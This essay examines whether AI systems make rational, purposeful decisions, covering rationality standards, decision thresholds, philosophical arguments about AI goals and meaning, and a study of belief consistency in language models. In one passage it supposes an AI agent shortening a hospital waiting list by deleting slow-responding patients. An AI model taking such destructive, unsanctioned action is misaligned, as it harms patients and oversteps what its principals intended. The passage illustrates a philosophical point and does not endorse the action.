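# Can AI systems be trusted to make rational, purposeful decisions?

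## What does it mean to make a rational, purposeful decision?

Rationality is a standard for judging what people believe and do. Roughly, a choice is rational if it makes sense given what the chooser knows and wants. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the word to machines for most of the field's history. However, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed this work in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no shared definition.

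The question has become practical because people now give AI systems real tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and carrying out multi-step jobs unsupervised. Some hold that today's AI only imitates reasoning, has no purposes of its own and should not decide anything important. Others reply that human decision-makers are unreliable too, and that people underrate machine judgement as often as they overrate it. The two sides often mean different things by "decision", "rational" and "purpose", so those words need to be defined first.

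### Outputs and decisions

Most of the systems at issue run on a large language model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language model as a random function. The model takes in a piece of text and produces a probability distribution over possible replies, and software draws one reply from that distribution. The same question can therefore get different answers.

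A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Generating and comparing several possible answers during these steps has substantially improved results on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

An AI agent is a model with a task and some tools, such as a web browser, that takes many actions in sequence with little supervision. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by a loop in which it perceives its surroundings, keeps track of the current state, chooses an action, takes it, and adjusts to the result. A single chatbot reply involves no such loop, and neither does a fixed script, which runs the same steps whatever happens. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a controller that turns someone's intent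 into procedures in the world, and not only as a generator of text.

A decision settles what to do when more than one course is open. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes the human version as reflection on what one is to do, and adds that this reflection itself moves people to act. A model's output may not settle what to do. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) points out that if a statistical model puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40%, the figure is no use for deciding on a biopsy unless someone knows whether 40% is high or low for that purpose.

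Who decides, then, depends on how the number is used. If a doctor sees a 40% risk and orders a biopsy, the doctor has made the decision. If the hospital connects the model to its booking system, so that any risk above 10% triggers an appointment, the hospital made the decision when it chose the rule. But an AI agent might read the patient's notes, work out what level of risk would justify a biopsy for this patient, and book it, without anyone having fixed the answer in advance. Working out what to believe or do when no rule dictates the answer is judgement in the ordinary sense, although the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith reserves the word for something stricter.

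### Three standards of rationality

A person is instrumentally rational when she chooses means that serve her ends, given what she believes. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who wants to give up smoking stops buying cigarettes. This standard takes the end as given, but with a machine it can be unclear which end to use. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that language models can look irrational without having failed at the goal they were trained for, because experimenters score them against a different goal.

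Coherence requires beliefs, preferences and choices to be consistent across different wordings and occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a person who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief to drop, but both can see that the two conflict without knowing anything about the person's evidence. That makes coherence fairly easy to test. Philosophers often treat instrumental failure as one kind of incoherence. An example is someone who intends to go shopping and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because a researcher can ask whether a system reaches its goal without asking whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question.

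The third standard is responding to good reasons, including reasons about which ends to pursue. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may have consistent attitudes, but he is ignoring strong reasons not to bet.

It is easy to meet one of these standards and fail another:

- **Good means, bad end.** A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) this case divides two theories. If reasons come from desires, he ought to press the button. If they come from what is independently valuable, presumably he ought not to, however well the means suit the end.
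- **Coherent beliefs, no evidence.** Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he goes on to conclude that he can fly, his beliefs fit together, and he still has no good reason to hold them.
- **Sensible steps, incoherent whole.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, then B for C, then hand over C plus some money to get A back. Every swap accords with her preferences, and she ends where she began, only poorer.
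- **Reasonable parts that clash.** Evidence may be loose enough to permit a 61% confidence in rain, or a 40% confidence in no rain. Anyone who holds both at once has probabilities that add up to 101%.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to shorten a hospital's waiting list, and the agent does so by deleting patients who have been slow to answer letters. Whether that decision is rational depends on which standard of rationality we apply.

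Philosophers disagree about whether the third standard should be called rationality. T. M. Scanlon and John Broome have reserved the word for coherence, while accepting that what a person has most reason to do also matters. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between coherence and reasonableness. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses opposing arguments that connect the two, on the ground that there is reason to take the means to an end only if the end is worth pursuing.

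The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. AI researchers have largely adopted this account, and *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects that it leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by "rationality". The objection seems right about how people use the word, but the minimal account can still be useful as long as nobody takes a finding that a system is coherent to mean that its aims are good.

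### A choice under uncertainty

Under the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, a rational agent maximises expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes well-known difficulties with this theory, including infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, probabilities too vague to express as a number, and people's aversion to risk. For many everyday choices, none of these difficulties arises and the calculation is short.

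Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to send a man for a prostate biopsy, an invasive and painful test. The probability that the man has a dangerous cancer is *p*. A needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm, and missing a cancer does *r* units.

- If the doctor orders the biopsy, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × 1, since the biopsy is needless only if there is no cancer.
- If she does not, the expected harm is *p* × *r*.

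Testing is the better choice when *pr* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of cancer and *r* is the harm of missing a cancer divided by the harm of a needless biopsy. This rearranges to *p* > 1/(*r* + 1), so if missing a cancer is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, each with a 5% risk of cancer. Testing all of them would mean 95 needless biopsies, while testing none would mean 5 missed cancers, which are as bad as 45 needless biopsies. So she should not test. At a 20% risk, testing everyone would mean 80 needless biopsies, while testing no one would be as bad as 180, so she should test. At exactly 10%, both choices are as bad as 90 needless biopsies.

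Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule to medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate and revise that work in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). Their version is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, *H* is the harm to a patient who does not, and *B*/*H* corresponds to *r*. The formula assumes that the harms stay the same whatever the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that it fails when doctors define the disease by the outcome they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the calculation then counts that outcome twice.

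The arithmetic does not determine *r*. Vickers and colleagues describe a younger man with school-age children, who dreads a missed cancer and would accept a biopsy at a low risk, and an older patient whose doctor doubts the value of early detection and would want a higher one. Both can be rational, but within limits. For this cancer, they think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before agreeing to a biopsy, which would mean treating a missed cancer as less than four times as bad as a needless test. The threshold varies much more between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which kills quickly and which doctors may therefore treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy.

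This small example involves all three standards. Applying the formula correctly is instrumental rationality, and using the same *r* for the same patient on Monday and Thursday is coherence. Choosing an *r* that reflects how cancer and biopsies affect people requires good reasons. A system could meet the first two standards perfectly with a terrible value of *r*.

The probability has to be right as well, because a rational decision based on a wrong one can turn out very badly. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a good model by ten. The model would still rank patients in the correct order, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and go home. His choice would be rational given what he believed, like that of the drinker in the Stanford Encyclopedia who mixes petrol with tonic because he thinks it is gin.

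### Whose purpose?

A thermostat's function is to keep a room at a set temperature, which it does by turning the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. On one early definition, the thermostat is also purposeful. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) held that purposeful behaviour requires feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the behaviour on the way. They excluded clocks, whose movement is orderly but doesn't lead to a final state, and guns, which people can fire at random. They included a torpedo that steers towards its target, and the same reasoning would include a thermostat.

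This definition picks out something real, but it is too broad to settle an argument about AI. A thermostat will heat an empty house all winter, and the "right" temperature is whatever its owner chose. A mere function like this comes from the people who build or use the device. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates this with a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. The machine can be used unmodified in Panama, where vending machines cannot tell the local quarter-balboa from a quarter. Accepting a quarter-balboa, once a mistake, is then correct, and accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

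Unlike a thermostat, a chess program selects means to an end, by searching through possible moves for ones that lead to a win. But its programmers assigned that end, which is why Dennett describes its goal of beating the opponent as artificial and derived. An ordinary chess program has no way to judge whether winning is worthwhile in a particular game, such as one against a six-year-old who is in tears.

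A purpose assigned by someone else can still become one's own, as it often does for employees. An accountant whose manager wants the books closed by Friday did not choose that goal, but she adopts it for her own reasons, such as wages, pride or loyalty. She can also notice that meeting the deadline would mean breaking the law, and then argue for another week or resign. She acts for a purpose in the full sense because she understands the goal and has other goals to weigh it against.

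AI agents fall somewhere between the chess program and the accountant. A user supplies the goal, but an agent may work out intermediate goals that nobody listed, and it can produce a fluent objection to its instructions. Whether the objection expresses a purpose or only resembles the objections in its training text depends partly on what purposes are. Dennett describes the contrast between original and derived meaning in order to attack it, because he thinks the rules for interpreting the drinks machine apply to people too. In *True Believers* (1981), he also defends a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough.

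### Kind and performance

Whether people can trust AI to make rational, purposeful decisions depends on two separate questions. The first is whether AI decides as people do, with beliefs, purposes and reasons behind the choice. The second is whether its decisions are good enough to rely on for a particular job, although on many accounts trust requires more than reliance. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that AI's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, makes related distinctions between human and rational, and between reasoning and behaviour. They observe that researchers usually assess behaviour because it is easier to see.

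A system can perform well at making decisions without being the kind of thing that has purposes. Vickers and colleagues describe an invented study in which 10% of the men have high-grade cancer and a statistical model estimates each man's risk. At a 10% risk threshold, using the model instead of sending everyone for biopsy is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancers. The model is a formula that has no purposes and doesn't understand what cancer is, but a urologist with those results would be right to use it. Expected utility theory doesn't set aստricter standard even for people. A separate encyclopedia entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, explains that the theory assesses the results of a decision procedure, and that a rational chooser need only act as if she were maximising expected utility.

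A machine could also be capable of rational, purposeful decisions and still be unreliable. If engineers reproduced a human mind in every detail, including its fatigue and prejudices, the machine could make such decisions in the same sense that a person can. But a hospital would have no more reason to rely on it than on an exhausted junior doctor at the end of a night shift.

The question of kind still matters, because knowing how a system reaches its decisions helps predict what it will do with a case unlike any in its record. If a patient mentions a symptom that is not among the formula's inputs, the formula will return the same number as before, whereas a doctor may change her mind. An answer about kind can therefore be evidence about performance, though testing is needed to find out how strong that evidence is. How good the performance must be depends, as it did with the biopsy, on how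 much harm each kind of mistake would do.

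## Why do some thinkers say that AI has no purposes of its own?

An AI agent can pursue a goal that its user supplies. Sceptics think it does so only in the way a chess program pursues checkmate, and that the goal belongs to the people around the machine. Their arguments include the claims that nothing matters to a computer and that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning. Most of these arguments combine a claim about how AI systems work with a claim about what a word such as "agent" or "judgement" means. Evidence could overturn only the claim about how the systems work.

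### "Just autocomplete"

The bluntest argument is that a language model predicts the next piece of text, so it is just autocomplete, and autocomplete has no purposes. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect examples of this reasoning from journalists and scientists and call it the "just an X" fallacy. For example, Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

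A sceptic can repair the argument by adding that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything it does" includes understanding questions and changing its mind, the sceptic has granted the abilities in dispute, and if it leaves them out, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This reply seems too quick. The sceptic could list only behaviour that both sides accept, such as which words appear on the screen, show that prediction accounts for all of it, and conclude that nobody has a reason to suppose there is anything more. But Cappelen and Dever also point out that nobody knows how to give such a complete explanation, either for language models or for brains, which blocks this version of the argument for now.

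Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating an AI's silly mistakes as proof that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and wander off mid-conversation, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts or plans.

More careful sceptics say that AI lacks a specific ingredient. Cappelen and Dever usually reply either that AI doesn't need the ingredient or that AI has it. They test whether an ingredient is needed by asking whether everyone who can think and talk has it. Sometimes they argue instead that AI clearly has the ability, so it must have the ingredient. If a suspect has signed a confession to a shooting, it makes more sense to conclude that the suspect owns a gun than to doubt it because most people in the area don't own one. Likewise, they think billions of conversations show that ChatGPT answers questions, so it must have whatever answering questions requires.

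This last argument is weaker than the others, because users would probably have the same impression even if the sceptics were right. Jaeger (2023) remarks in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that evolution has left people prone to see agency everywhere, which makes them easy to fool.

### Reckoning and judgement

In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgement, in his strict sense, is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it must also suit the situation. His 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the distinction at length.

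His forerunners included Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, and the philosopher John Haugeland. Weizenbaum contrasted judgement with calculation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Elliott Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the slogan that computers "don't give a damn" to Haugeland.

Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

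1. To judge, a system must be able to tell how the world is from how it represents the world, and it must care about the difference.
2. A system can care only if something is at stake for it.
3. Nothing is at stake for today's computers.
4. So today's computers reckon, but they do not judge.

Lucy Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes an example that bears on the first premise. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith objects that the computer not only fails to notice the swap but also has no way to distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick that was there when the user clicked.

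Whether a machine can draw such distinctions is an empirical question, and engineers can build much of this ability. An AI agent could record the stick's serial number, check it before and after copying, and report that somebody had switched the sticks. Smith might object that a serial number is only another description, which a cleverer trickster could forge, but such a trickster could also fool the user.

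It is harder to test whether an AI system cares about anything. Joshua Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, contrasts a program that labels a photograph as a cat with one that refuses to because the cat would then become dinner, and that cares that its refusal might offend the host. Schrier writes that no existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage, even in principle. As a claim about behaviour, this is now false, since chatbots refuse requests every day and will explain their moral grounds at length.

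Smith's defenders can say that these refusals are just further examples of reckoning. They may be right, but then no behaviour could refute the third premise, and they need to say what else would show that a system has a stake in something. Keer had a related difficulty with Smith's account. Parts of it seem to describe judgement as a definite ability, but elsewhere judgement becomes "something like phronesis", the Greek word for practical wisdom. She could not tell when he was outlining a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory.

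Hauser points out that people often lack judgement too, and that racism and sexism have existed in people for far longer than in algorithms. By Smith's standard, a clerk who stamps forms without thinking is also merely reckoning. Smith could answer that the clerk has the capacity for judgement and isn't using it. That preserves the difference in kind between the clerk and an AI system, but an unused capacity does little to help the person who submitted the form.

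The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks that Smith's verdict still holds. She argues that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith did not think this had to be true of every possible machine. According to Schrier, he held that current approaches fail to give a machine the involvement with the world that all living creatures have, since a creature may die if it gets the world badly wrong.

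### Life as the source of goals

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) connect agency with life much more precisely in *Transforming Agency*. They adopt a definition that sets three conditions for an autonomous agent, and their standard example of something that meets all three is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

| Condition | What it requires | How the bacterium meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane around them |
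| Normativity | The system's own make-up determines what is good or bad for it | Sugar keeps it going, and poisons damage its membrane or metabolism |
| Interactional asymmetry | The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It steers itself up the sugar gradient |

A nurse's care for a patient illustrates the last condition. The care may be good by the patient's own standards, but the patient is not the one acting. A system can also meet the conditions through something other than chemistry. People have habits that sustain one another, and an identity that sets standards for what they do. A woman who thinks of herself as a philosopher, for example, will work hard to get a paragraph right.

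Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails interactional asymmetry. An agent with memory and tools might come closer to meeting these conditions. Suppose a company gives such an agent a week to repair faults in the company's software. The agent keeps a file of notes, runs tests, searches the web and assigns tasks to other agents.

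The agent still fails the individuality condition, because engineers built the model and the company pays for the electricity and maintains the servers. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a language model's own activity does not directly affect it, but the notes weaken that point, because what the agent writes on Monday changes what it does on Thursday. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. The comparison also supports the opposing view, since the man in the film plainly has purposes.

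Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence that ChatGPT lacks normativity was that it never "realises" its mistakes unless someone prompts it. They acknowledge that reasoning models often check their own work, and an agent that runs a test, sees it fail and tries another repair does detect failure without a person's help. But their deeper objection still applies, because working software benefits the company, while nothing bad happens to the agent if the tests keep failing.

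The agent comes closest to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry. A chatbot waits for a prompt and responds. The agent also starts from a prompt, but after that, much of what it reads is its own text or the results of its own actions. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that such extensions let a model partly escape its reactive nature.

Some thinkers call AI behaviour "purpose-structured" rather than purposeful. They argue that a model's output resembles purposeful activity because people with purposes wrote its training text, but that the model has no concern for reaching a goal.

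The facts about notes, tests and electricity are empirical, but the requirement that an agent must sustain itself is part of a definition. It comes from a school of thought that ties the mind to living bodies and their activity. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a rival school, which treats thinking as information processing, can easily count language models as agents. On that view, a person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella draws an inference from a representation of the world, and a language model can draw the same inference.

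*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar split among functionalist theories, which define mental states by the role they play. If that role consists only of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires. Functionalists who think internal construction also matters may not agree, because these systems work so differently from people internally.

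Jaeger takes the argument from life further and concludes that no language model will ever set its own goals. He begins with how a cell manufactures itself. The cell makes proteins and other large molecules, and it controls what crosses its membrane to maintain an internal environment in which they can fold and assemble. Its basic goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective, data and computing environment from people, so Jaeger infers that it always acts on somebody else's behalf.

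This is a fair description of how today's systems come about. The premise that only self-manufacture can give a system goals of its own is more doubtful. Jaeger explains how organisms may have acquired goals, but this does not rule out other ways of acquiring them. Cappelen and Dever argue that training can create aims, such as producing true text, much as natural selection does. On a standard philosophical account, the heart has the aim of circulating blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. Training likewise preserves the settings of a neural network that score well and weakens those that score badly.

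Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also compare training to evolution. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network to improve its scores. They think this difference does not matter, because both processes give a clear sense in which the resulting system can work properly or go wrong.

The comparison with evolution does not account for purposeful decisions, since a heart has an aim in this sense but decides nothing. Jaeger's own standard has the same shortcoming. He says that natural agency requires no cognition or intention, so bacteria have it, but a bacterium cannot ask whether sugar is worth pursuing. A person's purposes can also work directly against survival, as a hunger striker's do. Jaeger mentions suicide as a curious exception and says that it takes considerable effort to subvert the survival instinct, but the striker's purpose is no less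 her own because it takes effort.

Some of Jaeger's other claims are easier to check. He says that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity and that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings. Yet Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models can explain jokes, although with notable limitations. Jaeger could call this mimicry. His prediction about goals is just as hard to disprove, because he says that language models are by definition programmed for a specific task. If an agent running a shop decided to open a second branch, he could trace the decision back to the original instruction to run the shop. Since he could explain any behaviour this way, his prediction is really a definition.

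### Borrowed goals

Jaeger's objection that an algorithm's goals come from outside is not enough to show that the algorithm has no purposes of its own, though many people find it decisive. An accountant's Friday deadline may also come from outside, and meeting it is still her purpose.

Most of what people want rests on drives they did not choose. Evolution and upbringing make them get hungry and care what their colleagues think of them. A sceptic will say that a person who is given a goal adopts it for her own reasons, but those reasons mostly rest on the same drives. If nobody can really have a goal that came from somewhere else, then people have hardly any goals either.

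Jaeger might reply that engineers want something from their model, whereas evolution is not an agent and wanted nothing from the accountant. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter to whoever ends up with the goal. Suppose that two girls love the violin, one because she heard it by chance on the radio and the other because her parents planned from her birth to raise a violinist. The second girl may have a complaint against her parents, but she doesn't love the violin any less.

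Engineers also have less control over a model's goals than this reply assumes. Cappelen and Dever point out that developers train models on more text than anyone could survey, and that they understand little of how the resulting network works.

A better argument for the sceptic is that a person's goals support one another. Barandiaran and Almendros describe each human task as part of a network of interests and plans that ultimately rests on preserving an identity. The accountant wants to meet the deadline because she wants to keep her job, and she wants the job because she has a mortgage and likes the work. These other goals can lead her to refuse to falsify a figure. They also remain if her manager cancels the deadline, whereas an AI agent typically just stops when a user cancels its task.

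How far this difference goes is largely an empirical question. Training gives a model tendencies that persist across tasks, such as refusing certain requests, and these can override the task it has been given. An agent that declines to falsify a figure resembles the accountant to that extent. The resemblance would be shallow if slightly different wording made the agent falsify the figure, and much deeper if the agent kept refusing under pressure and across many kinds of work.

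### Words without intentions

When an AI agent reports that it cancelled an order because the price had gone up, the sentence looks like a statement of purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that it states anything. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
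2. Language models cannot have the right ones.

It follows that what a language model produces has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning. They extend the point to all words, arguing that the link between a sound and its meaning is an arbitrary convention and that a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

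On their account, Sita has the intention if her concept of the animal corresponds to the word and a thought containing that concept leads her to speak. The intention need not be a conscious thought about language.

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how models process text. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. The word "bat" gets the same vector, a list of numbers that encodes it, whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Engineers then train the model to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the same type of network can process amino acid sequences, and that the network has no way to determine whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish.

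Much of this second premise is empirical, and the evidence counts against it. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the fixed vector is only a starting point. At each layer of the network, a mechanism called self-attention updates the vector with information from earlier words. The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between "the cricketer swung his bat" and "out of the cave flew a bat".

They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program to identify, from the model's internal activity, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted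 moves changed to match.

Other researchers traced the steps inside a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote poetry. Internal features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. This looks quite like the kind of internal representation Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for, one that comes before the words and helps explain them. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the Othello model chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

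Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further objection that these experiments do not address. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English, and whose writing has the same statistical patterns, but whose words have very different meanings. A model trained on that writing would plausibly end up with the same settings as one trained on English and produce the same sentences. So nothing inside the model would make its word "bat" refer to bats.

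Cappelen and Dever look for the connection outside the model. They argue that a model's training text connects it to the world in the same way that a chain of usage leading back to Plato lets people today talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker inherits the reference of a name only by intending to use it as others do. In an example they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. This part of the dispute is about what meaning is, so further experiments on language models are unlikely to settle it.

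Whether an AI system's words mean anything to it matters less for practical decisions than one might expect. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a chatbot by treating its output as if it were meaningful, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". A user who asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat can has learned something true. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the records are gone whether or not the word "delete" meant anything to the agent.

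Even if a model represents the world, it may not have purposes. A street map represents a city but has no goals. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models also have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They find some signs of planning in how models play games but judge the data inconclusive. They think the answer depends mainly on whether a model's output is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal.

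## Do AI systems act on consistent beliefs and preferences?

According to interpretationism, which Dennett defends, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational and has them. For an interpretationist, a test of how consistently an AI system behaves is therefore also a test of whether it has beliefs or desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson also held a version of the theory, and *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies it to language models.

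An observer can explain any single action by inventing a desire to fit it, so one set of beliefs and desires has to predict behavior across many situations. If a woman goes out on a wet morning without an umbrella because she wants to get soaked, she should also walk past the bus shelter and leave her coat open. Likewise, if an AI agent reports that a delivery will probably be late, it should also warn the customer and turn down a bet that the delivery will be on time.

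A rival explanation is that chatbots seem to have opinions because they work like libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her coauthors describe language models as a cultural technology that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald partly defend this view, arguing that even a new sentence can get its meaning from human writing, because the model took the words and grammar from there. But they think the view has difficulty explaining cases where a model makes up a name for something new. No earlier writer used that name for that thing, so the model cannot have inherited the reference. A simpler explanation is that the model intended to name the thing, and an interpretationist would count that simplicity as evidence that it did.

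Critics object that successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it doesn't show that it has those beliefs. An audience can predict what an actor playing a miser will do by supposing that he loves money, even if he gives his wages away. Interpretationists can reply that this supposition won't predict what he does offstage, which is why they require predictions to succeed across many situations. But if a machine behaved in every situation as though it loved money, an interpretationist would conclude that it did, and a critic who thinks love requires feeling would disagree. Behavioural experiments can't settle this disagreement, but they can show whether the predictions succeed, which anyone relying on an AI system needs to know whichever side is right.

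### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which attributed beliefs and desires must predict a system's actions "sufficiently well". They set out to measure how well beliefs do this. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
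- **A game of hidden roles.** In Werewolf, most players try to identify the werewolves among them. The model reads what one player has seen so far, and the unknown is whether another player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads a description of a survey experiment. The unknown is which of two groups had the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 differently worded prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of the 13 was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 formed four matched triplets, each of which presented the same choice in three ways. This is one triplet from the kidney cases, where *p* is the probability of disease:

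| Framing | What the prompt specifies | When to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | *p* of at least 1/3, as stated |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not | 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/3 |
| Error costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as a needless screening | 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/3 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the biopsy threshold. A model should answer yes to all three prompts if it estimates the risk at 40%, and no to all three if it estimates the risk at 25%.

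Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each model had a single hidden number for each case, *z*, which stands for its degree of belief. They assumed that, once *z* is fixed, the 16 answers have nothing further in common, so *z* has to account for every connection between them. For the yes-or-no decisions they used this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The values of *a* and *b* depend on the wording of the prompt, and *b* must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. Without restrictions like this one, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would be meaningless. The formula treats the numerical probabilities that the model reports as equal to *z* on average, which sets the scale.

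Suppose that *a* is 1.39 and *b* is 2. The model then has a 20% chance of saying yes when *z* is 20%, a 50% chance when *z* is 33.3%, and an 80% chance when *z* is 50%. Its actual threshold is therefore 33.3%, where yes and no are equally likely. With a larger *b*, the switch from no to yes would be sharper, and a model with a very large *b* would nearly always say no just below the threshold and yes just above it.

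To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from some of the cases and used them to predict others. They estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance. Among pairs of patients where a model recommended screening for only one, concordance is the share in which the prediction ranked that patient higher. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

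Highly capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number for each model, or using a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve the results. For the strongest models, the predictions also held for a framing or domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. One plainly stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together, with over 90% of their predictive power in the best models.

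A model can rank well and still use the wrong threshold, so Smolin and Wilder also compared each model's actual thresholds with the ones in its instructions. Of the three models whose results they show, the two weaker ones had strong framing effects, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder don't call the weaker models irrational for this, since reluctance to bet could be risk aversion.

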